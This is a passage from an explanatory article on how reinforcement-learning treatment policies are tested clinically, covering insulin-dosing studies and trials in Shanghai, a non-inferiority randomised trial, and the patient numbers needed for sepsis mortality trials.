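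Clinicians in a trial can usually override the system. Overrides don't reduce the sample, because the trial measures outcomes when clinicians work with the policy, which is what a hospital would introduce. However, clinicians are most likely to reject the recommendations that depart furthest from their habits. A trial with many overrides could therefore show that the system is safe but provide almost no evidence about the treatments clinicians rarely give.

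Insulin dosing was an early test case, because blood glucose responds within hours and can be measured several times a day. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learned a policy from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. The algorithm planned doses using a model of how each patient's glucose would respond. It also learned to imitate clinicians, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

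They first compared the policy with an expert panel on 40 past cases. Its doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Endocrinologists then judged its recommendations for 20 current patients at the bedside. Finally, 16 patients received doses guided by the policy for five days, and their doctors accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

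The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the policy. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, ate hospital meals and would probably have improved with ordinary dose adjustments. The result is better evidence that doctors will use such a system than that it outperforms them. The policy was also close to usual practice, since its doses on past records differed from the clinicians' by only about 1.1 units on average.

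Consultant360, a medical news site, describes a randomised trial of a related system in 149 adults, which doctors from the same Shanghai hospital helped to run. For five days, either the system or senior endocrinologists guided each patient's insulin doses, and doctors reviewed the system's advice every day. Patients' blood glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This met the trial's criterion that the system be no more than 6 points worse, but did not show that it was better.

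That system learned to predict doses from past records and did not use reinforcement learning, so the trial supports computer-guided dosing in general more than policies that try to improve on clinicians. A second randomised trial, with 140 patients planned, tests AI-assisted insulin dosing on general wards, where fewer diabetes specialists work. DecenTrialz's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* listed it as recruiting in August 2025.

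Learned policies for intensive care have much less evidence of this kind. Nonalgorithmic points out that the VentPilot study, for example, assigned no patients to treatment guided by the system.

Mortality trials also need far more patients than glucose trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 15%, a trial needs about 900 patients in each group. Detecting a fall to 18% with the same probability takes about 6,000 in each group. Small benefits are more realistic to expect in sepsis. ARISE FLUIDS was disappointing, and in November 2026 Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported that earlier use of the vasopressor vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock either.

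Larger claimed effects can be tested with fewer patients. The AI Clinician's estimated value implied a fall in mortality from 16.4% to 8% or less. If that were true, a trial with about 235 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about 470 patients in total, less than half the size of ARISE FLUIDS.
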